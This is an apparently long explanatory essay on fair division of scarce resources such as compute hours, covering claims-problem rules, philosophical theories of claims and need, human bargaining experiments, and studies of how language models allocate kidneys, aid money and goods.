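As *Historical claims problems* recounts, Hougaard and colleagues extended the standard rules in 2013 to problems in which each party has a baseline as well as a claim. The baseline could be read as a need floor. This reading fails if a party's need exceeds its claim, because we must then either cut the floor to the size of the claim, which leaves the need unmet, or let the need override the limit that entitlements impose.

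The problem is harder when the floors total more than the estate. Suppose an outage reduces the 150 hours to 100, and the teams need 55 and 60. The floors are now claims on an estate that is too small, so we again need a division rule. The proportional rule gives the teams 47.8 and 52.2 hours, CEA gives them 50 each, and the contested garment rule and CEL both give 47.5 and 52.5. These splits differ little, and all of them leave both teams short. If neither job can finish on less than its floor, every one of these splits wastes all 100 hours, whereas giving one team its full floor would complete one job.

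### The same minimum for everyone

With a single floor for everyone, no one has to assess each party's need, as they would to set separate floors. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of rules that guarantee each party an amount L, or its whole claim if that is smaller, and then divide the remainder in proportion to the unmet claims.

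With L = 40, each team first gets 40 hours. The remaining 70 are divided in proportion to the unmet claims of 20 and 140, which brings the teams to 48.75 and 101.25. With L = 0 there is no minimum, and the rule is the proportional rule. As L rises, the division moves towards CEA and reaches it at L = 60, when team 1 has its full claim. The family is called P-CEA because it runs from the proportional rule to CEA. English football's Premier League divides its broadcasting income on a similar principle, with an equal share for every club and further payments for performance.

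Two axioms characterise the family:

- Everyone gets at least L, or their full claim if it is smaller.
- Parties whose claims exceed L cannot change their joint award by shifting amounts of claim among themselves, as long as their total claim stays the same and nobody's claim drops below L.

In the proof, a party that claims L or less gets exactly its claim, because the minimum guarantees that much and no award can exceed a claim. Suppose two other parties claim L + s and L + t. If the second transfers its excess t to the first, the claims become L + s + t and L. The second party now gets exactly L, and their joint award has not changed. Let g(x) be the amount above L that a party claiming L + x gets. Then g(s) + g(t) = g(s + t), and since awards have upper and lower limits, g must be a straight line. Each party therefore gets the same fraction of its excess claim, so the remainder is divided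 proportionally.

The second axiom imposes no constraint when there are only two teams, because their joint award is always the entire estate. The axioms single out the family only when at least three claims are above L. The proportional rule satisfies the reallocation axiom but provides no minimum, while CEA provides the minimum but lets parties gain by reallocating claims.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest reading L as a subsistence level, such as a minimum number of calories. On this reading, a party that claims less than L does so because it has already met its essential needs elsewhere. That may be true of food aid, but team 1's claim is small because it paid for less of the cluster, which is unrelated to how much it needs.

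A common minimum also cannot serve needs that differ widely. When the teams need 55 and 60 hours, any L of at least 52.5 gives both of them enough. When they need 10 and 120, no L does, because team 2 gets at most 112.5 hours, at L = 0, and less as L rises. A mirror-image family of rules can meet these needs. It first deducts L from every claim, or the whole claim if that is smaller, and then divides the estate in proportion to the reduced claims. With L = 20, the reduced claims are 40 and 160, and the teams get 30 and 120 hours. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues compare these rules to medical triage, in which the most severely injured have priority. The comparison holds only if a larger claim indicates a greater need.

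### Claims as duties

This leaves open why need should affect a division. The best-known philosophical theory of such cases is in John Broome's 1990 paper "Fairness". There can be many reasons to give someone a good, but Broome calls a reason a "claim" only if it is a duty owed to that person. He argues that fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength.

A need can be the source of a claim, but it isn't always. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* gives the example of someone who needs an onion to cook dinner. A neighbour the cook has helped before may owe them an onion, but hardly anyone else does. So it matters what the organisation owes the teams. Team 1's need strengthens its claim if the organisation has a duty to the team to keep its fraud detection working, but not if retraining the model would only be useful. Even then, the organisation might have good reason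 to favour team 1, because on Broome's view fairness is one good among several, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

Broome did not want "proportion" taken too precisely. He held that equal claims require equal satisfaction, stronger claims require more satisfaction than weaker ones, and weaker claims require some satisfaction. The last condition rules out always serving the strongest claim first and leaving the others with nothing if the supply runs out.

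Suppose a man owes 20 to one creditor and 60 to another and has only 40 left. Under the theory, paying them 10 and 30 is fair, but oddly, so is paying them 5 and 15 and keeping 20, since the proportions are the same. Brad Hooker objected in 2005 that fairness is also partly absolute, so each creditor should get what the man owes them, however he treats the other. Piller replies that Broome made two demands of claims, that "they should be satisfied, and they should be satisfied proportionally", and that only the second is a matter of fairness. On Piller's view, the man who keeps 20 acts wrongly but not unfairly. In this example the disagreement is largely about whether to call the wrong unfair, since both sides think he should pay out all 40.

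Wintein and Heilmann imagine a man who has 80 and owes 20 to one creditor and 60 to another. The first creditor needs his money twice as much, and the man is obliged to take this into account, so the first claim is twice as strong. Satisfying the claims in proportion to their strength would mean paying the first creditor 20 and the second only 30, leaving 30 unpaid even though the man can pay both debts in full. Wintein and Heilmann find this absurd, so they keep Broome's principle of proportional satisfaction but give priority to satisfying claims as far as possible.

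Their absolute priority rule starts from the weighted proportional shares. Anyone whose share exceeds their claim gets the full claim, and the others divide the remainder in the same way. If the debtor again has 80 but there is also a third creditor, owed 40, whose claim is as strong as the second's, the weighted shares are 22.9, 34.3 and 22.9. The first creditor is owed only 20, so he gets 20, and the other two divide the remaining 60 into 36 and 24. Under the same rule, if team 1's claim were three times as strong as team 2's, its weighted share would be 75 hours, but it would get only the 60 it claimed.

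Broome's theory also applies to the outage, when the cluster has 100 hours and neither team can use less than its floor. The hours are then in effect indivisible, and for indivisible goods Broome recommends a lottery with chances in proportion to the strength of the claims. According to Piller, this is second best because the loser's claim goes unsatisfied, but at least people with equal claims get equal chances. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) responds to an objection by James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood that weighted lotteries are unacceptable for indivisible goods. The lottery is difficult to apply in practice because the chances depend on the same ratio of strengths that the weighted proportional rule requires.

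### Does fairness require proportional shares?

Since Broome did not define "proportion" precisely, his theory doesn't tell a distributor exactly what to hand out. Curtis (2014) tried to derive the proportional rule from the general principle that a distributor should satisfy each claim as far as possible while treating all claims equally. In *How to be fairer*, Heilmann and Wintein (2015) use the theory of claims problems to show that the derivation fails, because CEA and CEL also hand out the entire estate and treat claims equally, CEA by equalising awards and CEL by equalising losses.

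One could still defend the proportional rule by requiring further properties. H. Peyton Young proved in 1988 that it is the only rule that hands out the whole estate, treats equals equally, is self-dual and satisfies composition. Composition means that dividing the estate in two instalments, with the second based on the claims still outstanding, gives the same result as dividing it all at once. Heilmann and Wintein reply that composition may be convenient but has nothing to do with fairness. Without composition, the Talmud and random arrival rules also satisfy the remaining properties.

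They suggest that the right rule depends on what the numbers represent. If the numbers are debts, proportional division has some advantage. If they are resources that people need to survive, CEA may be fairer, because it helps everyone reach a minimum. CEL may suit losses on risky investments. The suggestion about survival is right only when needs are of similar size. CEA always gives a party its full claim or at least an equal share of the estate, so it covers any need of up to 75 of the 150 hours, as long as the party claims at least as much as it needs. It does not guarantee enough hours to a team that needs 120.

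Heilmann and Wintein also consider Broome's notion of a claim too narrow, because people often have to divide things that nobody owes them. In one of their examples, three people own unmatched gloves and earn more by pooling them to sell as pairs. Coalition games can handle this case, because the division can be based on how much each person adds to the earnings. But this doesn't account for need. Someone with cold hands and no gloves would get nothing under the Shapley value, because they add nothing to the earnings.

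*On Fairness and Claims* (Tomlin, 2012) raises a different problem. If fairness means satisfying claims proportionally, it cannot help determine who should have which claims. Suppose team 2 could afford three quarters of the cluster only because the organisation had always given it an unfairly large budget. Broome's formula would still start from the team's claim to 180 hours.

Piller's partial answer is that Broome never meant to supply a full theory of where claims come from. Applying the formula requires a prior moral judgement about what people have a claim to. If patients have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have a stronger claim to scarce treatment than the old, but if they have a claim to medical attention, age makes no difference. Similarly, what team 2 needs depends on whether it has a claim to finish its experiment or to get a precise result. This defends Broome's theory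 within its intended scope, but it means accepting Tomlin's point that the fairness of the claims has to be settled outside the theory.

### When need should govern

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, contemporary theorists of distributive justice have largely ignored needs, although people often appeal to them when they discuss social justice. David Miller is an exception. In *Principles of Social Justice* (2001), he argues that need is the principle for close communities such as families, desert for associations such as firms that people join for a purpose, and equality for fellow citizens.

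By this standard, two teams in a business should probably divide the cluster according to what they contributed, while two agents acting for members of one family should divide according to need. But many groups are mixed. Colleagues who have worked together for years may be a community as well as a firm, and it is then unclear whether Miller's principle favors contribution or need.

Even where need governs, we still need a rule for turning needs into shares. Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice*, asks first whether we can draw a clear line between needs and mere preferences, and then whether justice always puts the greatest needs first, spreads resources in proportion to need, or sometimes permits triage. These rules can give very different divisions. Suppose the outage leaves only 58 hours, team 1 needs 55 and team 2 needs 60, and neither has any use for less. If the greatest need comes first,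 team 2 gets all 58 hours and still cannot finish. In proportion to need, the teams get 27.7 and 30.3, and neither finishes. Triage passes over team 2, whose need the cluster can no longer meet, and gives team 1 its 55 hours. Miller approaches such questions through both philosophical analysis and evidence of how people judge them.

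## How people divide when claims and needs conflict

Much of the evidence on how people judge such questions comes from economists, who either ask people to divide a resource among others, as an arbiter would, or have them bargain over money for themselves. The parties in their bankruptcy experiments have different claims but no stated needs, whereas the recipients in an older survey about dividing fruit have different needs but no claims.

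### What impartial people find fair

In *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2004) asked students in Vienna to imagine two people who had always shared a budget of 2,490 according to performance. The better performer had received 1,640 and the other 850, but the budget had fallen to 2,050. The students had to say what a neutral arbiter would consider a fair division. The 30 who answered gave the better performer 65.2% on average, close to the proportional share of 65.9%.

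Another 29 students saw the same problem with claims of 1,980 and 510. On average, they gave the better performer 75.4%, below the proportional share of 79.5% and almost exactly the share under CEA. Their answers varied a good deal, though, and more of them (14 of 29) were closest to the proportional rule than to any other.

Gächter and Riedl also explained four rules to another group, showed the awards each rule would produce, and asked its members to rank them. The proportional rule came first in 46 of the 60 rankings, constrained equal losses (CEL) in nine, constrained equal awards (CEA) in three and the equal split in two.

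These answers concerned imaginary people, and no money depended on them. In *Fairness in bankruptcy situations*, Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues (2015) put real earnings at stake. Over 31 short rounds, 109 students at a Norwegian business school built up claims on five make-believe firms by doing tasks such as adding numbers. Some of the firms then went bankrupt with only 35%, 50% or 65% of what they owed. The students acted as arbiters in bankruptcies where they had no claim, and their decisions determined what other students took home. From 426 decisions, Cappelen and colleagues estimate that 85.4% of the arbiters followed the proportional rule, 11.5% CEL and 3.1% CEA.

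The decisions varied more than these percentages suggest. The arbiters split the money equally in 21.6% of cases and gave the smaller claimant nothing in 16%. In 14.8% of cases they gave someone more than their claim, or gave the smaller claimant more than the larger one. The statistical model assigns every arbiter to one of the three rules, which do not include the equal split, and treats whatever does not fit as noise. On average, the smaller claimants held 29.6% of the claims and received 33.1% of the money. The proportional rule is therefore the best single description of the decisions, but many arbiters gave the smaller claimant slightly more than a proportional share.

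In the cluster example, arbiters like these would probably give team 1 its proportional 37.5 hours, which are useless to it. But nobody told the students in Norway or Vienna that one party needed the money more.

### What people agree to when the money is their own

In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2003), 45 pairs of students played the heads of two departments in a firm and bargained over a similar budget. The winner of a general knowledge quiz had a claim to a salary of 1,660 points, and the loser had a claim to 830. A dice roll then had an eleven in twelve chance of cutting the total to 2,050. If that happened, the pair had 15 minutes to agree on a split by exchanging offers and messages by computer. If they failed, both got nothing, so the quiz winner had no more bargaining power than the loser.

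The quiz result still shaped the talks. Before they began, each student privately stated what a neutral arbiter would consider fair. On average, quiz winners said 64.0% for the winner and losers said 61.6%, which left the losers 38.4%. Both sides then opened with offers that favored themselves more than the split they had called fair. Winners who made an opening offer asked for 71.6% on average, and losers offered them 52.4%.

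The pairs that agreed gave the winner 60.5% on average. The most common agreement gave the winner 67%, the proportional share, and only 11% of agreements were equal splits. Seven pairs, or 16%, failed to agree. Ideas of fairness also affected how long the talks lasted. In 23 of the 45 pairs, the shares the two students considered fair added up to more than the budget. These pairs took more than 12 minutes on average to agree, while pairs whose fair shares added up to less than the budget took just over seven.

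In their companion study, Gächter and Riedl ran the same kind of negotiation with the two sets of claims from their questionnaire. The table shows the percentage of the budget that goes to the larger claimant. The bargainers made the fairness judgements in the middle column, and outsiders made the other fairness judgements.

| | Claims 1,640 and 850 | Claims 1,660 and 830 | Claims 1,980 and 510 |
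|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CEA | 58.5 | 59.5 | 75.1 |
| Proportional | 65.9 | 66.7 | 79.5 |
| CEL, contested garment | 69.3 | 70.2 | 85.9 |
| Average fairness judgement | 65.2 | 62.8 | 75.4 |
| Average agreement | 57.3 | 60.5 | 58.5 |

CEL and the contested garment rule share a row because they give two parties the same awards whenever neither claim exceeds the estate. Support for one in these experiments therefore supports the other equally.

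With the most unequal claims, the bargainers gave the larger claimant 17 percentage points less than outsiders thought fair. Gächter and Riedl explain this gap by pointing to two obvious solutions. One is to split the budget in proportion to the claims. The other is to split it equally, because both parties face the same penalty for failing to agree. The more unequal the claims, the further apart these two solutions are. The claims did have an effect, since pairs who bargained over the same budget without any claims always split it equally.

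Gächter and Riedl conclude that the bargains come closest to CEA, but the evidence for this is thin. With claims of 1,980 and 510, 15 of the 22 agreements were closest to an equal split, five to CEA and two to the proportional rule. CEA came out ahead only because the comparison averages each rule's rank over all the pairs. CEA lies between the equal and proportional splits, so it was second best for most pairs and rarely far off. An equal split also gives the smaller claimant 1,025 points, twice the claim of 510, so most of these pairs ignored the cap that distinguishes CEA from an equal split. With claims of 1,640 and 850, there were only nine agreements.

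The gap between judgement and bargaining is also much smaller when the same people do both. In the experiment with claims of 1,660 and 830, the students thought that 62.8% was fair and agreed on 60.5%. Gächter and Riedl asked another 22 pairs the fairness question before the quiz, when nobody knew who would have the larger claim. The future winners and losers gave almost identical answers, 61.8% and 62.3%, and the agreements averaged 62.3%. But these answers did not predict how each person bargained, whereas answers given after people learned their role did. Gächter and Riedl suggest that people commit themselves to a view of fairness once they know what they stand to gain from it.

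Merkel and Vanberg, in *Multilateral bargaining with subjective claims under majority vs. unanimity rule*, found the same tension between equal and proportional division in groups of three. In their experiment, 198 students in Heidelberg earned points in a quiz, and each point added five euros to the group's pot. All three members then proposed a division and voted on every proposal, and the computer picked one proposal to count. That proposal needed all three votes to pass in some groups and only two in others. If it failed, the pot shrank by a fifth and the group tried again.

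The pot equalled the sum of the members' contributions, so if those contributions were claims, every standard division rule would return each member's own money. But when agreement had to be unanimous, nearly all proposals lay between that division and an equal split, and people tended to favour whichever of the two gave them more. Where one member had contributed 60% and the others 20% each, the large contributor proposed the exact proportional division 57% of the time, and the small contributors about 30% of the time.

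When two votes were enough to pass a proposal, two members could have shared the whole pot and left the third with nothing. Only about one in six proposals did this, compared with about two thirds in a similar earlier experiment with money that nobody had earned. Still, small contributors offered a member who had put in 60% of the pot less when they didn't need that member's vote, an average of 40% of the pot rather than 49%.

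### The proportional rule as a meeting point

To settle, bargainers have to find a split that each expects the others to accept, and a familiar rule can help them do so. Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, studied this with 300 students in Alicante. They played in groups of three, with claims of 49, 46 and 5 on an estate of 20, and each player chose one of three rules:

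| Rule | Claim of 49 | Claim of 46 | Claim of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Proportional | 9.8 | 9.2 | 1 |
| CEL | 11.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

If all three players chose the same rule, they received the awards it prescribes. Three of the games differed in what happened when they disagreed:

- In the first game, the computer cut each player's claim to the largest award that any of the chosen rules would give that player. It then applied the rules to the new claims, and so on. If even one player chooses CEA, this process ends at the CEA awards.
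- In the second, everyone received a proportional share of half the estate, and the computer applied the chosen rules to the other half in the same way. One vote for the proportional rule is enough to make it the outcome.
- In the third, everyone received the smallest award that any of the chosen rules would give them, and the process continued with the remainder. One vote for CEL is enough.

The smallest claimant could therefore secure their favourite rule by choosing it in the first game, the middle claimant in the second and the largest in the third. Players saw this quickly, and between 96% and 98% of rounds ended with the rule this player preferred. Players who could impose a division generally did so, whatever the group might have thought fair.

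The fourth game gave nobody such power. Players received the award under their chosen rule only if more players had chosen it than any other, and otherwise they paid a small fine. All three players could therefore avoid the fine by settling on any one of the three rules. When the players saw only a table of payoffs, all three chose the proportional rule in 28% of the first ten rounds and 66% of the last ten. When the instructions told them that a bank had gone bankrupt and that they were its depositors, its shareholders or charities it had promised to support, all three chose it in 55% and 89% of those rounds. Groups almost never settled on CEA or CEL. Most of the smallest claimants also came to choose the proportional rule, although it gave them 1 and CEA would have given them 5.

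This result may partly reflect compromise rather than a shared sense of fairness. In this problem, the proportional rule was the middle claimant's favourite and everyone else's second choice. One player described it as an "intermediate solution that was neither our best nor our worst option". Herrero and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of numbers may have helped the rule to win. But players settled on it much less often without the bankruptcy story, even though the same compromise was available. The story probably reminded them of how people usually settle debts.

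Two agents that each know the proportional rule could use it in the same way, to avoid a failure to agree that would leave both worse off. But the rule's usefulness in helping agents agree is no evidence that it is the fairest rule.

### What the numbers stand for

Herrero and colleagues also gave the same claims and the same three rules to 164 other students, who chose as arbiters. They changed only the story:

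| Who the parties are | CEA | Proportional | CEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors of a bankrupt bank | 6% | 89% | 5% |
| Shareholders of the bank | 6% | 68% | 26% |
| Charities the bank had promised to support | 12% | 46% | 42% |
| Creditors of someone who has died | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Sons whose father promised them too much | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| Taxpayers with unequal incomes | 11% | 56% | 33% |

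The proportional rule was the most popular choice in all six stories, but its lead ranged from 83 points in the story about depositors to four in the one about charities. Only 16% of the students chose it in every story. In the taxpayer story, the "award" is the tax each person pays, so CEL takes nothing from the poorest person and leaves the two richer people with equal incomes after tax.

Herrero and colleagues take the support for CEL as a sign that people favour it where claims reflect needs. They cite an earlier questionnaire on health care in which respondents slightly preferred CEL. The charity story fits this reading only loosely, because the bank had promised larger sums to charities of greater social relevance, which is not the same as greater need.

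Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, tested need directly. Most of their respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who answered a question at the end of their entrance examination. In the question, Jones and Smith are to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and neither has a prior claim to any of them. Both want the fruit only for its "vitamin F", and want as much of the vitamin as possible. Jones's body extracts 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's extracts 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. Respondents chose the division they considered fairest from five options.

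Other groups saw the same numbers with a different meaning. In one version, the numbers described tastes. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and disliked avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In another, they described beliefs about how much of the vitamin the fruits contained, and nobody knew the true amounts. In every division except the first, Smith gets all the avocados and the rest of the grapefruit.

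| Division | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each fruit to each person | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit to Jones | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit to Jones | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit to Jones | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit to Jones | 2% | 35% | 7% |

Jones gets 800 milligrams from eight grapefruit, and Smith gets the same amount from the other four and the avocados. When the numbers described needs, most people chose this division, which meets both needs equally. Hardly anyone gave Jones all the grapefruit, although that produces the most vitamin in total. Giving Jones all the grapefruit was the most popular choice when the numbers described tastes.

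Yaari and Bar-Hillel then reduced the amount Smith's body gets from each fruit. At 20 milligrams per fruit, Jones has to give up four more grapefruit to keep the two equal, and again 82% of respondents chose the equal division. At 9.1 milligrams, Jones would keep only two grapefruit, and support fell to 38%. Equal division reduced the total by 11% from its maximum in the first version, 44% in the second and 69% in the third. Most respondents therefore accepted a large loss to meet needs equally, but only a minority accepted the loss of 69%.

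Few respondents compensated for tastes in this way. When Smith would pay only 20 cents a pound instead of 50, 6% chose the division that made up for the difference, and 47% gave Jones all the grapefruit. A party therefore does much better if others see what it wants as a need rather than a taste.

The details of a need also affect how people divide. In a further version, grapefruit contained only vitamin F and avocados only vitamin G. Smith needed only G. Jones needed F, but had to take half a milligram of G to absorb each milligram of F. The possible combinations of health benefits for Jones and Smith were the same as in the first version, yet only 37% of the 110 respondents now chose to equalise the benefits. Another 38% gave Jones all the grapefruit, which Smith could not use, and halved the avocados, which both needed. This follows the reasoning of the contested garment rule, under which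 a party gets what the other has no use for and they split the rest. The respondents therefore considered who could use each fruit as well as how well each division would meet the two needs.

Respondents gave quick answers to hypothetical questions, choosing from a short list. Their answers were fairly stable, though, as economists who heard similar questions at seminars mostly answered the same way. A more important limit is that Jones and Smith can always use more of the vitamin, whereas team 1's need is met at 50 hours. We therefore cannot tell from the survey whether people would put a need floor ahead of everything else. We also cannot tell how much of a claim they would set aside to meet a need, because neither Jones nor Smith has a claim.

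The Vienna negotiations do not show how need affects bargaining power. Both students lost everything if they failed to agree, so neither was in the weaker position that the Friday deadline can put team 1 in.

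## How language models divide when asked to be fair

Researchers have asked language models to divide something among other people or to judge a finished division. In most of these studies the model is an arbiter with no stake in the result. The studies deal with medical care, aid money and household goods, and none combines recognised claims with stated needs, as the cluster example does. We therefore have to infer from them how a model might divide the 150 hours.

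### Need in medical decisions

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case ended in a choice between two medically defensible actions that served different ethical values. For example, a hospital committee might have to decide whether to pay for one patient's extremely expensive therapy or keep the money for others. The models did not see the names of the values. Each model answered each case once and had to reply with a single letter.

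When one of the two actions served justice, the models chose it 57% (Qwen3-14B) to 70% (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B) of the time. No model chose actions serving any other value as often. Zhao and colleagues distinguish four kinds of justice: priority for the greatest need, correction of unequal access, equal distribution, and the greatest overall benefit. Equal distribution accounted for the largest share of the models' justice choices, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that models overwhelmingly favour equal allocation over need.

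The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The reported comparisons set justice against the patient's autonomy or welfare, not equality against need. The size of each part may also reflect how many cases involved that kind of justice. The label "equality" covers concern that a costly therapy takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model that declines to fund the therapy is limiting one patient's award for the sake of others, not giving everyone the same amount.

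The setting may also have pushed the models towards justice. A committee made the decision in about nine in ten of the justice cases that named a decision-maker. In cases where autonomy was one of the two values, the GPT models' odds of choosing it were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. We also cannot tell whether people would have chosen differently, because the only people involved were six reviewers who checked the cases GPT-4.1 had written.

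### Equal need, unequal blame

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) asks models to allocate one kidney between two patients with equal need. The patients differ only in that patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs. The model can give the kidney to either patient or decide at random. In the earlier human study that supplied the scenario, 67.6% of people chose patient A, 3.2% chose patient B and the rest left it to chance.

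Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, in ten sessions per condition. The reasoning versions chose patient A in 9.4% of answers and the others in 24.7%. Most models decided at random nearly every time, with exceptions such as Llama-4-Scout, which almost always chose patient A.

The models did hold patient B responsible. In a companion scenario, they rated the patient's responsibility for the harmful behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for people. But the models rated deciding on that basis as much more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9). In their written reasoning, they usually acknowledged the responsibility and then disregarded it for the sake of equal treatment. Rewording the random option as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" made no difference.

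Broome recommends an equal lottery for an indivisible good when claims to it are equally strong. If the patients' claims to the kidney come from their need for it, the models' answer fits this theory better than the majority human answer does. But the two patients need the kidney equally, so the experiment doesn't show what models do when one party's need is greater.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers seems to contradict this result. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to choose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model answered 14 such questions 60 times. People chose the less popular patient in about 17% of their answers, while no model did so in more than 6%. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when given that option, although people often did.

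The two results are compatible. In the later study, the patients were identical except for past behaviour, which the models treated as an unfair basis for the decision. In the earlier study, the patients also differed in ways the models would act on, such as age.

Dickerson and colleagues also compared how models and 289 people weigh several attributes together. They made up eight patients, each young or old, a light or heavy drinker, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer, and asked which patient to choose in each of the 28 possible pairs. Each model went through the pairs 30 times. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People were more willing to trade one attribute against another.

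In another set of cases, chosen because they divide people, models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, and people gave more weight to how long a patient had waited. Waiting time is the closest thing to a claim in these cases, while years gained are a benefit. If models treated the cluster the same way, they would favour the team that could do more with the cluster hours over the team with the larger claim. This is a large extrapolation, though, and the patient descriptions don't include how urgently each person needs the kidney.

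Training can shift these choices. After Dickerson and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 3,960 human decisions, its accuracy in predicting people's choices between two patients rose from 58% to 77%. The four models they trained also began to flip coins, but mostly when the person had made a definite choice.

### Dividing money among people in need

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) comes closer to a claims problem, because the resource is money and the model can divide it in any way. Fourteen models each saw 840 sets of two, four or five requests for help with rent, medical costs or education, and divided $10,000 among the requests in each set. Lukk varied the names, to suggest different races and genders, and the cause of the hardship. For example, one person who can't pay the rent was laid off after months of weak sales, another quit in the hope of finding something better, and another was fired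 for missing shifts because of drinking.

The models overwhelmingly split the money equally when the requests in a set differed only in the names. When the causes of the trouble differed, they gave more to people whose trouble came from outside than to those who had brought it on themselves. People tend to judge welfare claimants the same way. The cause affected the split several times as much as race or gender did.

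Blame therefore affected how models divided money, but rarely who got the kidney. This may be because a model can reduce an award of money slightly, whereas a patient who isn't given the kidney gets nothing, and because the kidney scenario offered a lottery as a neutral option. Blame concerns the cause of a hardship rather than its size, so we can't infer from these awards how much more a model would give to someone who needs twice as much.

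Lukk's results are also a reason to distrust equal splits in simple tests. The average gap between racial groups was $36 when only the names differed, and $121 when the requests also told different stories, which made the purpose of the test less obvious. A model that splits hours equally between two teams with identical descriptions may split them unequally when the descriptions look like ordinary work requests.

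### Equal value, no envy or the highest total

Other studies use goods that people value differently. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) illustrates the competing ideas of fairness with two people and three goods. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | What the division achieves |
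|---|---|---|---|
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35 / 35 | Equal value |
| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45 / 40 | No envy: neither prefers the other's goods |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 / 65 | The most for whoever gets least |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 / 40 | The highest total value |

Unlike an equal split, equal value equalises how much people value what they get rather than the amounts. It can also be wasteful, as in the first row, where the division leaves good 2 unused.

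Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division in ten problems of this kind from a 2007 questionnaire, 100 times per problem. In one problem, a single division gave everyone exactly equal value. People chose it more often than any other, 32.6% of the time. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

In another problem, three people share three goods and five units of money:

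| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the good with their own number, persons 1, 2 and 3 value their shares at 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to person 2 brings everyone to 45, but person 3 still envies person 1 for having good 1. Giving it to person 3 removes the envy but leaves the values at 45, 40 and 50. The first division was proposed by 55.1% of people and the second by only 12.7%, so most people used the money to remove inequality rather than envy. GPT-4o proposed the equal division in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never did.

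Across the ten problems, the models mostly proposed divisions that could not be improved for one person without making someone else worse off, even if the values were very unequal. They also often proposed divisions in which nobody would prefer someone else's share. However, the numbers in these problems describe tastes. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents equalised benefits far more readily when the numbers described needs, and Hosseini and Khanna did not test whether models do the same.

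### Choosing from a menu

The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna listed four or five divisions and asked the models to pick the fairest. GPT-4o chose the division that gave everyone exactly equal value in more than 60% of its answers to each of the five problems tested. Claude did so in more than 70% of its answers to each problem except the one that included money. Gemini and Llama still chose equal value less than 2% of the time, and Gemini usually picked the division with the highest total value.

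GPT-4o and Claude therefore failed to propose equal divisions at least partly because they did not find them. Their explanations also suggest this. The models tended to hand out the goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, which seldom produces equality, and they made errors in comparing the values. Even when instructed to care about inequality, GPT-4o produced the most equal division only about 17% of the time.

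These models date from 2024. Current models are much better at arithmetic and search, so the gap between what they propose and what they pick from a menu is probably smaller. A menu also introduces bias, because someone has to choose the options. In this experiment, the options were mostly the divisions that people had proposed most often.

### Stating the objective

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on larger problems, typically with five people and 15 goods. They generated 200 random problems for each setting and added 4,835 real ones from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things.

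The main measure of fairness allows one person to envy another's bundle of goods, as long as removing a single item from that bundle would end the envy. A division that meets this standard scores 100%. If someone values their own bundle half as much as what remains of another person's after the removal, the score is at most 50%.

When asked simply to be "fair", the models reached between 92% and 94% of the highest possible total value, but their average fairness scores were 36% for Claude, 35% for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini. A standard algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's values scored 100% on fairness and reached 86% of the highest total, only six to eight percentage points less than the models.

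Cookson and colleagues then tried two other instructions. One gave the standard above as a definition of fairness. The other posed the same task as a mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness or people. The definition raised the fairness scores of all three models, but the scores still fell as the conflict between fairness and total value grew. With the mathematical version, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini stayed stable, while Claude continued to favour total value.

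Cookson and colleagues suggest that the word "fair" leads models to mix the stated criterion with ideas of fairness they already have. If so, a principal who wants the hours divided by CEA should give the agent the formula rather than ask for a fair split. The principal should also check the result, since the formula made less difference to one of the three models.

The models divided goods in much the same way whether the prompt described them as objects for people, heirlooms for siblings or machines for teams in a company. But the description was only one line long and gave no reason why a team might need its machines. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so some of their low fairness scores may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a preference for total value.

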